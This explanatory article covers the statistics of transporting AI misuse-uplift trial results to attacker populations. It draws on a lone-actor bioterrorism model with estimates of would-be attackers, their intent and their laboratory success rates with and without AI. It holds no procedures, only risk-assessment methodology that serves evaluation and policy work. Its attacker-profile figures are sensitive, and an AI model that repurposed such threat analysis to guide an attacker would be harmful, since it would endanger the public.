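# How estimates of AI misuse uplift depend on assumptions about who the attackers are

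## What does it mean to apply an uplift result to attackers?

In research on AI risks, *uplift* is the change in a person's chance of completing a task when they have access to an AI system. Researchers are most concerned about harmful tasks, such as producing a dangerous virus or breaking into a protected computer network, because an AI system that helps amateurs with them increases the number of people who could do serious damage. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they measure uplift in volunteers and use the results to estimate uplift for attackers. That estimate depends heavily on assumptions about who the attackers are. Statisticians and epidemiologists developed the tools for this kind of inference in medicine, where doctors have a similar problem whenever a drug trial enrolled patients unlike their own.

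The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such experiments, lists several conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the improvement of one model over another. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that not every study finds a gain, so an uplift estimate can be zero or negative even though the word suggests that AI always helps.

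### The trial and its average

In an *uplift trial*, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI and compare how often each group, or arm, succeeds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, describes the usual arms as a treatment arm with AI tools and a control arm with basic internet access but no AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to AI models plus the internet or to the internet alone. Such a trial measures how much AI helps people who can already search the internet, which may be much less than it would help people who can't.

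Each volunteer has two possible results, Y(1) with AI and Y(0) without it, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The effect of AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person works under only one of the two conditions. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect instead. It makes the two arms alike on average, in both recorded and unrecorded traits, so the control arm's success rate is a fair estimate of how the AI arm would have done without AI. If 6.7% of the AI arm and 2.9% of the control arm succeed, the estimated average uplift is 3.8 percentage points.

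That average describes the people who took part. Random assignment determines which participants get the AI, not who joins the trial. People join because they live near the laboratory, saw an advertisement, have several free weeks and meet the entry rules. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described this as a central constraint on misuse studies. The people of greatest interest cannot be recruited, so students or professionals, who have different motives and incentives, take their place. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls a truly representative sample "probably impossible" for this kind of study and recommends recording each participant's traits as fully as ethics rules allow.

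### Traits that change how much AI helps

A trial's average uplift may not apply to attackers, because some traits, called *effect modifiers*, change how much AI helps a person. If AI helped everyone equally, an average of 3.8 points would apply to students, professionals and attackers alike. When a trial's volunteers and the people of interest have different mixes of effect modifiers, their average effects will usually differ. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason why average effects from clinical trials do not directly apply to patients outside them.

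A trait can greatly affect a person's chance of success without being an effect modifier, which is a trait that changes the difference in success rates between the study arms with and without AI. Suppose steady hands add five percentage points to a person's chance of success whether or not AI is available. Both arms then gain the same five points, so the difference between them stays the same.

Laboratory experience is the most obvious trait that could change how much an attacker gains from AI, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of an AI system that strongly benefits novices and does nothing for experts, and warns against applying a result from a mostly novice sample to experts. An expert who already succeeds nearly every time has little room to improve. On a hard task, it is just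 as plausible that experts would benefit more, since a beginner may not notice that an AI answer is wrong, or may understand the answer but be unable to carry it out. Skill with AI may also matter. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a person who had never used such tools, and possibly quite a different result for the same person six months later.

The symbol τ(x) stands for the average uplift among people with a given combination of traits x. If x records only whether a person has laboratory training, τ(x) has two values, one for beginners and one for trained people.

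### The transport formula

Applying a trial to attackers means averaging the same group effects with different weights. Let q(x) be the share of attackers who have traits x. The full set of these shares is the *attacker distribution*, Q. The *transported uplift* is

τ_Q = Σ q(x) τ(x)

where Σ is an instruction to add up over every group. In words: take the uplift for each type of person, multiply it by the share of attackers who are of that type, and sum. The trial's own average has the same form, with the shares of volunteers in place of the shares of attackers.

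In an example with invented numbers, AI raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 3%, a gain of 2 percentage points, and a trained person's chance from 20% to 40%, a gain of 20 points. Nine in ten of the volunteers are beginners, while the attackers are half beginners and half trained people.

| | Beginners | Trained people | Trial (90% beginners) | Attackers (50% beginners) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
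| Success without AI | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| Success with AI | 3% | 40% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Uplift in points | 2 | 20 | 3.8 | 11 |

The trial average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points. For the attackers it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 points, almost three times as much. Both averages are correct. The AI system and the task are the same in each case, and the averages differ only because the two groups contain a different mix of people.

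Whether attackers gain more from AI than volunteers do depends on the unit. The uplift in percentage points is larger among the attackers (11.0, compared with 3.8 in the trial), but the ratio is smaller. The same AI system multiplies success by 2.3 in the trial (6.7 divided by 2.9) and by 2.0 among the attackers (21.5 divided by 10.5). The two measures move in opposite directions because trained people succeed more often without AI. Percentage points are easier to average across groups because the formula uses the group effects directly, whereas averaging ratios also requires each group's success rate without AI.

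An equivalent calculation weights each volunteer by their type's share of attackers divided by its share of the trial, which is why the method is commonly called *reweighting*. In the example, a beginner gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a trained volunteer gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The trained volunteers, who make up one tenth of the trial, therefore carry half of the weight in the final answer.

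### What the formula takes for granted

The formula gives the right answer only if volunteers and attackers with the same measured traits would gain equally from AI, an assumption called *exchangeability*. In the example, it means that a trained attacker would, on average, gain the same 20 points as a trained volunteer. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) states the assumption this way: once one knows a person's effect modifiers, learning whether that person was in the trial does not help predict how much they would gain. Attackers may still succeed more often than volunteers, as long as their advantage is the same with and without AI. Many methods papers assume more. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026), for instance, starts from the condition that among people with the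 same measured traits, the outcomes themselves, and not only the gains, have the same distribution in both populations.

The trial must also include volunteers of every type that exists among the attackers. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues, 2022) uses body mass index as an example. If a drug's effect depends on weight and everyone in the trial had an index above 35, no reweighting can produce an estimate for lighter people, because the trial has no data on them. Similarly, a trial that admits only beginners can't estimate the effect for trained attackers, τ(trained), so the sum can't be calculated.

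Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. Researchers can, in principle, compare the types of people in the trial with the types in the population of interest. Exchangeability, according to Dahabreh and colleagues, cannot be tested with the observed data, because the data contain no outcomes for people outside the trial. When the population of interest is attackers, even comparing types is difficult. Medical researchers usually have a sample of the patients they care about, perhaps from a register, with their ages and diagnoses. No register of attackers exists, so the shares q(x) have to come from a small number of known cases and from expert judgement.

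Reweighting also adjusts only for differences between people. Ling and colleagues note that differences in setting, treatment or outcome are separate threats to validity, and the method assumes there are none. If attackers would use a newer model than the volunteers did, or attempt a longer and harder task, reweighting would not correct the estimate, even with a perfectly accurate distribution of attackers.

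### Three ways for the estimate to be wrong

An analyst who reports an uplift of 11 points may be wrong because the trial was small (sampling error), because the attackers do not split evenly (an unknown attacker distribution), or because trained attackers differ from trained volunteers in ways that change the uplift (unmeasured effect modifiers). A larger trial reduces only the sampling error.

*Sampling error* is the error that arises by chance because a trial tests only a sample of people. Suppose the trial in the example had 200 volunteers. Twenty of them would be trained, ten in each arm, and one extra success among ten people raises their success rate by 10 points. Since these twenty people carry half of the weight, the transported estimate is very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to 31 points. A trial of 20,000 volunteers with the same mix would narrow this to about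 9 to 13 points, but recruiting more trained volunteers would be much cheaper. More generally, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises that testing whether an effect varies between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the average effect.

Adding volunteers to the trial does not improve the estimate of the *attacker distribution*, q(x), because none of the volunteers are attackers. A trial with 20,000 volunteers could establish quite precisely that beginners gain 2 points and trained people gain 20, but we would still know no more about how many attackers are trained.

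The same is true of *unmeasured effect modifiers*, which *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as the most commonly discussed reason why people with the same measured traits respond differently inside and outside a trial. Suppose persistent people in the trained group gain 30 points and the others gain 10. Half of the trained volunteers are persistent, so the trial finds an average gain of 20. If 80% of trained attackers are persistent, they would gain 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points on average, and the transported uplift would be 14 instead of 11. If the researchers had measured persistence, they could have included it in x, but they would also have needed to know how common it is among attackers. Because they didn't measure it, a larger trial would only bring their estimate for the trained group closer to 20.

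Econometricians draw this division between statistical imprecision, which vanishes as the sample grows, and *identification problems*, which remain at any sample size (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*). Manski credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first stating the distinction formally, in 1949, and adds that identification problems are often the dominant difficulty.

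In 2021, two large surveys overestimated how many American adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose because the people who answered differed from those who did not. One survey had about 250,000 responses a week and the other about 75,000. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that these large samples produced tiny margins of error around the wrong figures. Researchers could detect the error because health authorities kept an independent count of vaccinations, but no such count exists for what attackers gain from AI.

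### Ranges that come from missing knowledge

If the attacker distribution is unknown, analysts must assume one to get a single number for transported uplift. Otherwise, they can report every value that remains possible. A quantity is *partially identified* when the data and stated assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. The lowest and highest values in the range are its *bounds*. The range is useful only if it is narrower than −100 to 100 percentage points, which is the full range possible for a difference between two success rates.

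In the example, if exchangeability holds but nobody knows anything about the mix of attackers, the transported uplift is still a weighted average of 2 and 20 points, so it must lie between them. If we also assume that at least half of the attackers are beginners, the upper bound drops to 11 points.

Uncertainty grows far more when the trial leaves out a group of attackers. If all the volunteers had been beginners and the attackers were known to split evenly between beginners and others, the transported uplift would be 0.5 × 2 plus half of an unknown number between −100 and 100. That gives a nearly useless range of −49 to 51. One could assume that AI never turns a success into a failure, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists as a standard way to improve such worst-case bounds. The range becomes 1 to 51, but the uplift is certainly positive only because the assumption rules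 out harm. An AI system that gives confident wrong advice could well make this assumption false. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the recommended practice of starting with what the data alone imply, then adding assumptions step by step and reporting how much each narrows the range.

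Readers easily confuse bounds with a confidence interval because both are written as a range. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials, and it shrinks towards a single point as the trial grows. Bounds describe what would remain unknown even with unlimited volunteers. The data also give no reason to favour any value inside the bounds. With bounds of 2 and 20, the midpoint is 11, but preferring 11 to 3 or 19 requires a further assumption about the attackers.

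A real analysis has both problems at once. Vansteelandt, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2006), in *Ignorance and Uncertainty Regions as Inferential Tools in a Sensitivity Analysis*, use the term region of ignorance for the range that missing knowledge causes, and uncertainty region for the wider range that includes sampling error as well. For the two-group example, assuming exchangeability, the approximate figures in points are:

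| Volunteers in the trial | Attackers known to split evenly | Mix of attackers unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −9 to 31 | −19 to 59 |
| 20,000 | 9 to 13 | 2 to 24 |
| Unlimited | 11 | 2 to 20 |

Adding volunteers helps in both columns at first. Beyond 20,000 volunteers, adding more makes almost no difference in the right-hand column, and the money would be better spent on learning about attackers.

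Exchangeability requires a different method, because there is no natural limit on how badly it might fail. The analyst chooses a *sensitivity parameter*, a number for how strongly an untestable assumption may fail. Dahabreh and colleagues use functions that describe how far average outcomes differ between people inside and outside the trial who have the same measured traits. The simplest version for uplift uses a single number, δ (delta), which is the extra gain of attackers over volunteers with the same measured traits, averaged over the attacker distribution. If exchangeability holds, δ is zero. The true uplift for an even split is 11 + δ points, and the persistent attackers described above correspond to a δ of 3. If the analyst assumes that δ is between −5 and 5, the true uplift is between 6 and 16 points.

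Molinari treats this kind of sensitivity analysis as a complement to partial identification. A sensitivity analysis starts with assumptions strong enough to give one number and then relaxes the most doubtful of them, while partial identification starts with weaker assumptions that give a range and then adds stronger ones. With either method, the range is only as good as the limits used to produce it. An analyst who caps δ at 5 points needs a reason from outside the trial for choosing that cap.

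## What is known about who the attackers would be?

Analysts who want to reweight a trial must estimate the distribution of attackers without a sample of them. Attackers are few, they hide, and most of the people who matter for a forecast have not started planning an attack. The most serious attacks also have no precedent, since no terrorist has yet deliberately caused an epidemic. Analysts therefore piece the distribution together from case histories, incident databases, counts of people with relevant training, and expert judgement.

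Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that people who assess AI misuse routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or specify them inconsistently. Zhang wants evaluators to describe the attacker they have in mind before they run a test, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial.

### Stand-ins in trials

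In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and discussed 16 studies in detail. Seven of these studies dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse by an attacker. Most of the 16 studies recruited whoever was easy to reach, through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. The median study had 110 participants.

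According to the interviewees, the volunteers who stand in for attackers have different motives and incentives, so an uplift estimate depends on how well the task, payment and framing reproduce what an attacker would do. Prize money can imitate an attacker's determination, but it also gives people in the control arm a reason to cheat by using AI. Researchers also make compromises unrelated to attackers, such as choosing a more uniform group of volunteers so that results vary less and fewer people drop out.

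These are the judgements of people who run trials, and none of those interviewed had compared volunteers with attackers. The study therefore gives good reason to think that the two groups differ, but it doesn't show how much they differ or which group AI would help more. Paskov and colleagues list statistical adjustment after the trial, including reweighting, among the partial remedies for recruitment problems, but reweighting needs a target mix that trials cannot supply.

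### Past cases and who is missing from them

Known attackers have varied widely in training. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), investigators concluded that the perpetrator had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and the skill to use it. The suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent tens of millions of dollars on weapons but failed several times to produce biological agents before it turned to the nerve gas sarin.

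In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) looked for people who resembled a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic. The closest parallels were Ivins, a member of Aum Shinrikyo, the former professor and mail bomber Ted Kaczynski, and Eric Harris, a pupil who built explosives and took part in a school shooting in 1999. All four used or sought other weapons, so counting them as evidence requires judging what they would have done if they had been able to use modern biology.

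Databases contain more cases but less detail. The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, records 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon, 263 of them successful. Only 48 entries are individuals who pursued biological agents, and only 13 of those sought something other than a toxin. Education is unknown for about half of the cases. Among the rest, at least half had been to university. A handful of people is too few to estimate the share of graduates reliably. Even if they were a random sample, three graduates out of six would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 88%.

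The recorded cases are only those that somebody noticed, so they are not a random sample. Righetti points out that successful attempts are easier to observe than failed ones, and that a person who plans for a month and then gives up may leave no trace. Police forces also keep some cases quiet, and US state and local authorities are not required to report every ideologically motivated crime they prevent. The number of missing cases is uncertain. Public sources list about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, while some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year had such intentions.

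Most of these gaps make recorded attackers look more skilled and determined than attackers in general. Arrests can have the opposite effect. Studies of lone terrorists have found that between 21% and 76% of them revealed something about their intentions beforehand, depending on what the researchers counted as a leak, so police files probably overrepresent careless people. A record that combines successful attacks with arrests contains both distortions in unknown proportions.

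Evidence of actual AI misuse would be more direct. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) distinguishes between whether an AI system could serve a malicious purpose, how well it would perform, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Uplift trials provide evidence about performance, but estimating the distribution of attackers requires evidence of observed use. Even records of observed use would omit anyone who went undetected.

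### Righetti's model of lone actors

Righetti's report includes the numbers needed to work out an attacker distribution, which few other sources provide. Its model covers attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Any distribution taken from the model therefore excludes state programmes and larger groups. Righetti chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to increase their chances.

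The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given education and enough money
- the share of them who could produce a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory
- the rate at which people try
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths that would follow

The first four differ between people with a PhD in laboratory ("wet-lab") biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. Righetti's central values are:

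| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Intent, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Laboratory success without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success with AI (assumed) | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |

Intent here means spending at least a month of effort on the attempt in a given year. Operational success means that someone already capable of the laboratory work obtains materials, sets up a laboratory, avoids the police and carries out the release. Righetti's summary table labels the operational success figures as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the detailed estimates behind the table show that they are success rates.

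The success rates with AI don't come from a trial, so any uplift calculated from them is hypothetical. Righetti asked what would follow if a future trial found that AI raised the success rate of people with STEM bachelor's degrees by 10 percentage points, to 11%. Righetti then assumed that the same system would double the success rate of PhDs and multiply that of the remaining group by ten.

The rates without AI are also estimates. Righetti knew of no public study measuring how well non-experts do this kind of laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues did not publish their trial until the following year. The available evidence was inconsistent. An earlier panel of 12 experts estimated a 55–75% chance of success for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices. Forecasters' answers to a separate survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM bachelors. Estimates based on error rates in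 other kinds of technical work were 13% and 0.02%. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%, with ranges of 5–50% and 0.1–4%. For the remaining group, the detailed estimate is 0.05%, which the summary table gives as 0.1%.

The population counts have a firmer basis. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant PhD in the United States. Righetti counted 16 years' worth of these graduates, a figure that allows for the field's growth and for outdated skills, then assumed that 60% could afford the equipment and multiplied by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. Righetti rounded the result, about 87,000, to 100,000, then raised it to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. The final range is 40,000 to 400,000, a tenfold spread, compared with a hundredfold spread in the intent estimates for both PhDs and people with STEM bachelor's degrees.

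The intent rates are the weakest part of the table, and they differ from the rate in Righetti's own appendix. The appendix ends with a rate of one person in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million, which is one-thirtieth of the table's rate for people with STEM bachelor's degrees. An error in one of the comparisons may explain part of the gap. The appendix divides 32 plots against US presidents by the adult population over the same decades and gets one plot per 400 million people per year, but the main text gives 32 plots per 400 million.

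With the table's values, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of a lone-actor epidemic is 0.15% without AI. In the AI scenario it is about 1%, partly because Righetti also doubles the intent rates of STEM bachelors and of the remaining group. Both estimates rise and fall with the intent rates, but an attacker distribution is less sensitive to errors in those rates because it consists of shares. If every intent rate were 30 times too high, there would be 30 times fewer attackers but the same mix.

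### Two mixes from one table

Multiplying the size of each group by its intent rate gives the number of people who would try in a year. For PhDs this is 150,000 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.045, or about one person every 22 years. Multiplying that number by the rates of laboratory and operational success without AI gives the number who would succeed.

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
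|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers per year | 0.045 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Share of would-be attackers | 2% | 23% | 76% |
| Chance of success without AI | 13.4% | 0.33% | 0.033% |
| Successful attackers per year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| Share of successful attackers | 70% | 23% | 8% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

People with neither a biology PhD nor a STEM degree make up three quarters of those who would try, but biology PhDs make up 70% of those who would succeed. The PhDs' share is so much larger among those who succeed because each of them is about 400 times as likely to succeed as someone in the largest group. The mix of successful attackers does not depend much on which inputs are used. It becomes 76%, 20% and 3% with the success rates from Righetti's detailed tables, and Righetti's own yearly attack probabilities for the three groups imply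 70%, 20% and 10%.

Reweighting a trial requires the mix of would-be attackers. Uplift is the change in a person's chance of success if they try, so the average has to include everyone who would try, whether or not they would succeed. The same conclusion follows from counting attacks. If N people try in a year and q(x) is the share of them with traits x, then AI adds

Σ N q(x) τ(x) = N τ_Q

successes a year. The transported uplift, τ_Q, gives the correct number of added successes only if its weights are the shares of people who try.

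The mix of successful attackers would be a particularly bad substitute, because it describes people who would succeed without AI, so AI cannot turn their failure into success. That mix shows which groups would be behind attacks in a world without AI, which would be useful to a police force deciding whom to watch today.

Yet a mix based on case histories may look more like the successful attackers than like everyone who tried. A group's share of the historical record is proportional to q(x) × v(x), where v(x) is the chance that an attempt by someone in that group becomes known. If only successes became known, v(x) would be the chance of success, and the record would be 70% PhDs even though PhDs made up 2% of the people who tried. If every success and one failure in a hundred became known, the record would be about 18% PhDs, 23% STEM bachelors and 59% others, which is still far from the true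 mix of attempts.

An analyst could in principle correct for this by dividing each group's share of the record by v(x), but the result would be extremely unstable. If only successes became known, each recorded PhD would represent about seven who had tried, and each recorded person from the largest group would represent about 3,000. Adding or removing a single case would therefore change the result completely. The values of v(x) are also guesses.

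### Whether intent goes with skill

Multiplying a group's size by its rate of intent and then by its chance of success treats intent as independent of skill within that group. This means assuming that a STEM graduate who wants to cause an epidemic is as likely to be good at laboratory work as any other STEM graduate. Righetti does link intent to skill across groups, giving PhDs ten times the intent rate of STEM bachelors and thirty times that of the remaining group.

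Experts gave Righetti two reasons to expect a connection. Biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and people are more likely to attempt something they expect to achieve. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to start than someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance. Both arguments apply equally within and between groups. If they are right, STEM graduates who become attackers are better at laboratory work than those who volunteer for trials, and reweighting by degree would not correct for this difference.

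There is little direct evidence of how much intent rates differ between groups. It consists of one suspected case, that of Ivins, and a survey whose respondents thought PhDs were far more likely to try. If every group had the same intent rate, the would-be attackers would be 0.07% PhDs, 9% STEM bachelors and 91% others. Raising only the PhDs' rate from 0.03 to 3 per million, the two ends of Righetti's range, raises their share of would-be attackers from 0.2% to 15%. A panel of outside reviewers chose broadly similar inputs, but they had first read a draft that included Righetti's reasoning.

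A different view, common in writing on AI and terrorism, is that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap, and that AI could give the skills to those with the intent. *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes this idea to the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky. The overlap could be small even if skilled people are not unusually peaceful, because two rare traits seldom coincide even if neither makes the other less likely. In Righetti's table, PhDs are the group most inclined to attack, yet only about one would-be attacker in 300 could succeed without AI. An absence of skilled attackers in the past is therefore weak evidence about whether skill and intent are connected.

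### Traits the groups do not capture

Righetti divides people by education because the data and the earlier literature are organised that way, and mentions wealth and initiative as possible alternatives. Zhang's scheme has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Education covers the first two at best. Righetti uses money only to exclude people who could not afford a laboratory.

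The time a person is prepared to spend may matter as much as their degree. When estimating laboratory success, Righetti assumes that half of the people still working give up with each doubling of the time spent, whatever their education, but does not separate patient attackers from impatient ones. In the forecasting survey, the median estimate of a STEM graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combined with Righetti's dropout rate, these estimates imply that people who kept going for at least a year would account for 63% of the group's successes, although fewer than one in ten would last that long.

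Persistence could also change how much AI helps. Righetti gives an example in which ten people are willing to work for one month, and two of them would continue for three. One month allows a single attempt with a 10% chance of success, while three months raise the chance to 50%, so on average 1.8 of the ten succeed. If AI let people fit three months of attempts into one, all ten would have a 50% chance, and on average five would succeed. The entire gain would come from the eight less persistent people, whose chances would each rise by 40 percentage points. A trial that pays everyone to stay for the same number of weeks would not reveal this difference.

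Teamwork is largely missing too. Righetti counts a group of up to five as a single actor with a single level of education, although a team can divide the work and check each other's mistakes. It is unclear whether a team would gain more or less from AI than a person working alone. AI might help the person working alone more by replacing a missing colleague, or it might help a team more because a team has more knowledge to test its advice against.

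Attackers also need secrecy, while volunteers can work openly. The model includes secrecy under operational success, as an obstacle outside the laboratory, and assumes that it doesn't affect how much AI helps with laboratory work. That assumption may be wrong. An attacker who is afraid to ask a colleague or supplier for advice has more use for an AI system that answers questions, but one who fears that the AI company is monitoring conversations may avoid the best models or ask vague questions. Attackers may also differ from volunteers in their skill with AI. Researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested measuring this skill in volunteers, but nobody has measured it in attackers.

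Adding these traits to the model would make the groups more realistic but their shares harder to estimate. If each of Zhang's six attributes had just three levels, there would be 729 types of attacker, but the CBRN database has only 13 individuals who sought a biological agent other than a toxin.

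## How much does estimated uplift change with the mix of attackers?

Suppose researchers knew exactly how much AI helps each type of person and were unsure only about the share of attackers of each type. The transported uplift would then be a weighted average of known numbers with unknown weights, and they could calculate every value it might take.

The three groups in Righetti's model make a convenient example. With the success rates assumed there, AI raises the chance of laboratory success by 20 percentage points for biology PhDs, by 10 points for people with a STEM bachelor's degree and by 0.9 points for everyone else. Four different mixes of these groups give very different averages:

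| Mix of attackers | PhDs | Bachelors | Others | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group has the same intent rate | 0.07% | 9% | 91% | 1.7 |
| Would-be attackers, with Righetti's intent rates | 2% | 23% | 76% | 3.3 |
| Case histories that include every success and 1% of failures | 18% | 23% | 59% | 6.5 |
| Case histories that include only successes | 70% | 20% | 10% | 16 |

The AI system and the gains are the same in every row. The average uplift should be calculated using the mix of everyone who would try an attack. An analyst who took the mix from successful attacks instead would overstate the average almost fivefold.

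### Limits on the shares

Transported uplift is linear in the shares, so moving one percentage point of the attackers from one given group to another always changes it by the same amount. Replacing one attacker in a hundred from the "others" group with someone with a PhD adds 0.19 points (a hundredth of 20 − 0.9), while replacing them with someone with a bachelor's degree adds 0.09 points.

This makes the bounds easy to find with a *linear program*, a calculation that finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the weights must obey linear limits. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 100%, and the analyst adds whatever other limits seem defensible. For example, PhDs might make up between 0% and 10% of attackers, and bachelors between 10% and 50%. The highest possible uplift comes from starting each group at its minimum, then giving the remaining share to the group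 that gains most until it reaches its cap, then to the group that gains next most, and so on. PhDs get 10%, bachelors get 50% and the others get the remaining 40%, so the upper bound is 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 7.4 points. Assigning the share in the opposite order gives no PhDs, 10% bachelors and 90% others, for a lower bound of 1.8 points. With dozens of groups and overlapping limits, a computer can still find the bounds almost instantly.

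Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, follow the step-by-step practice that Molinari describes, in a study of how the effect of small loans varies with features of a country such as its interest rates. For the attackers, the steps are:

| Assumptions about the shares | Lowest uplift | Highest uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 20 |
| PhDs are at most 10% | 0.9 | 11 |
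| Bachelors are also at most 50% | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| Bachelors are also at least 10% | 1.8 | 7.4 |

The cap on PhDs accounts for most of the change in estimated uplift. It is an assumption about the rarest group of attackers, for which there is one suspected case. For readers who reject this assumption, the table includes estimates without the cap.

Limits can also contradict each other. Boyarsky and colleagues point out that when no solution satisfies all the restrictions, the restrictions conflict with the evidence. If an expert said that PhDs were at most 5% of attackers, bachelors at most 30% and others at most 60%, the shares could add up to no more than 95%, and the analyst would have to go back to the expert.

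The limits of 10% and 50% are round numbers chosen for illustration. Righetti's ranges for intent offer a less arbitrary starting point. They run from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people per year for PhDs, and from 0.003 to 0.3 for each of the other two groups. These are 90% ranges, so they leave some probability outside, but an analyst can treat them as firm limits to see what they imply. Holding the size of each group fixed:

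| Intent rate that varies | Uplift in points |
|---|---|
| PhDs only | 3.0 to 5.5 |
| Bachelors only | 1.6 to 7.8 |
| Others only | 1.0 to 6.0 |
| All three at once | 0.9 to 9.9 |

The estimate depends most on the intent rate of bachelors, even though PhDs gain twice as much from AI. Bachelors are so much more numerous that even a hundredfold change in the PhDs' rate leaves PhDs a small minority of attackers. Learning more about bachelors' intent would therefore narrow the estimate more than learning about PhDs' intent. The upper limit of 9.9 points is well below the 16 points that successful attacks would suggest, because no combination of rates within Righetti's ranges produces a set of would-be attackers that is 70% PhDs.

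AI could itself change the mix by encouraging people to try. Righetti's AI scenario doubles the intent rates of people with bachelor's degrees and of others, which lowers the PhDs' share from 1.7% to 0.9% and the average uplift from 3.3 to 3.1 points. The average hardly moves because the two largest groups grow together. The number of laboratory successes that AI would add changes much more, from about 0.09 a year with the original attackers to about 0.17 with the extra ones. Transported uplift measures how much AI helps a person who tries, so it leaves out the successes that come from more people trying, which are about half of the 0.17.

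### Percentage points and ratios

A mix with more PhDs has a larger estimated uplift in percentage points but a smaller one as a ratio. AI adds the most percentage points to a PhD's chance of success but only doubles it, while it multiplies the chance by 11 for someone with a bachelor's degree and by 10 for anyone else.

| | Would-be attackers | Case histories with only successes |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 0.64% | 14.2% |
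| Success with AI | 3.9% | 30.3% |
| Difference in points | 3.3 | 16.1 |
| Ratio | 6.1 | 2.1 |

*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) explains why the two measures behave differently. The difference weights each group by its share of the population, while the ratio weights each group by its share of the successes that would happen without AI. PhDs are only 2% of would-be attackers but account for 53% of the laboratory successes without AI, so their ratio of 2 gets 53% of the weight.

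As a result, the ratio is extremely sensitive to the number of experts. If none of the would-be attackers had PhDs, the difference would fall only from 3.3 to 3.0 points, but the ratio would jump from 6.1 to 10.8. The earlier limits on the shares also narrow the range of the ratio much less, from 2–11 to 2.7–10.9, compared with 0.9–20 points to 1.8–7.4 points for the difference.

Among people without PhDs, the pattern is reversed. Any mix of people with and without bachelor's degrees gives a ratio between 10 and 11, while the difference ranges from 0.9 to 10 points. An analyst who was sure that no attackers had PhDs could therefore state the ratio with some confidence, even while knowing little about how many had bachelor's degrees.

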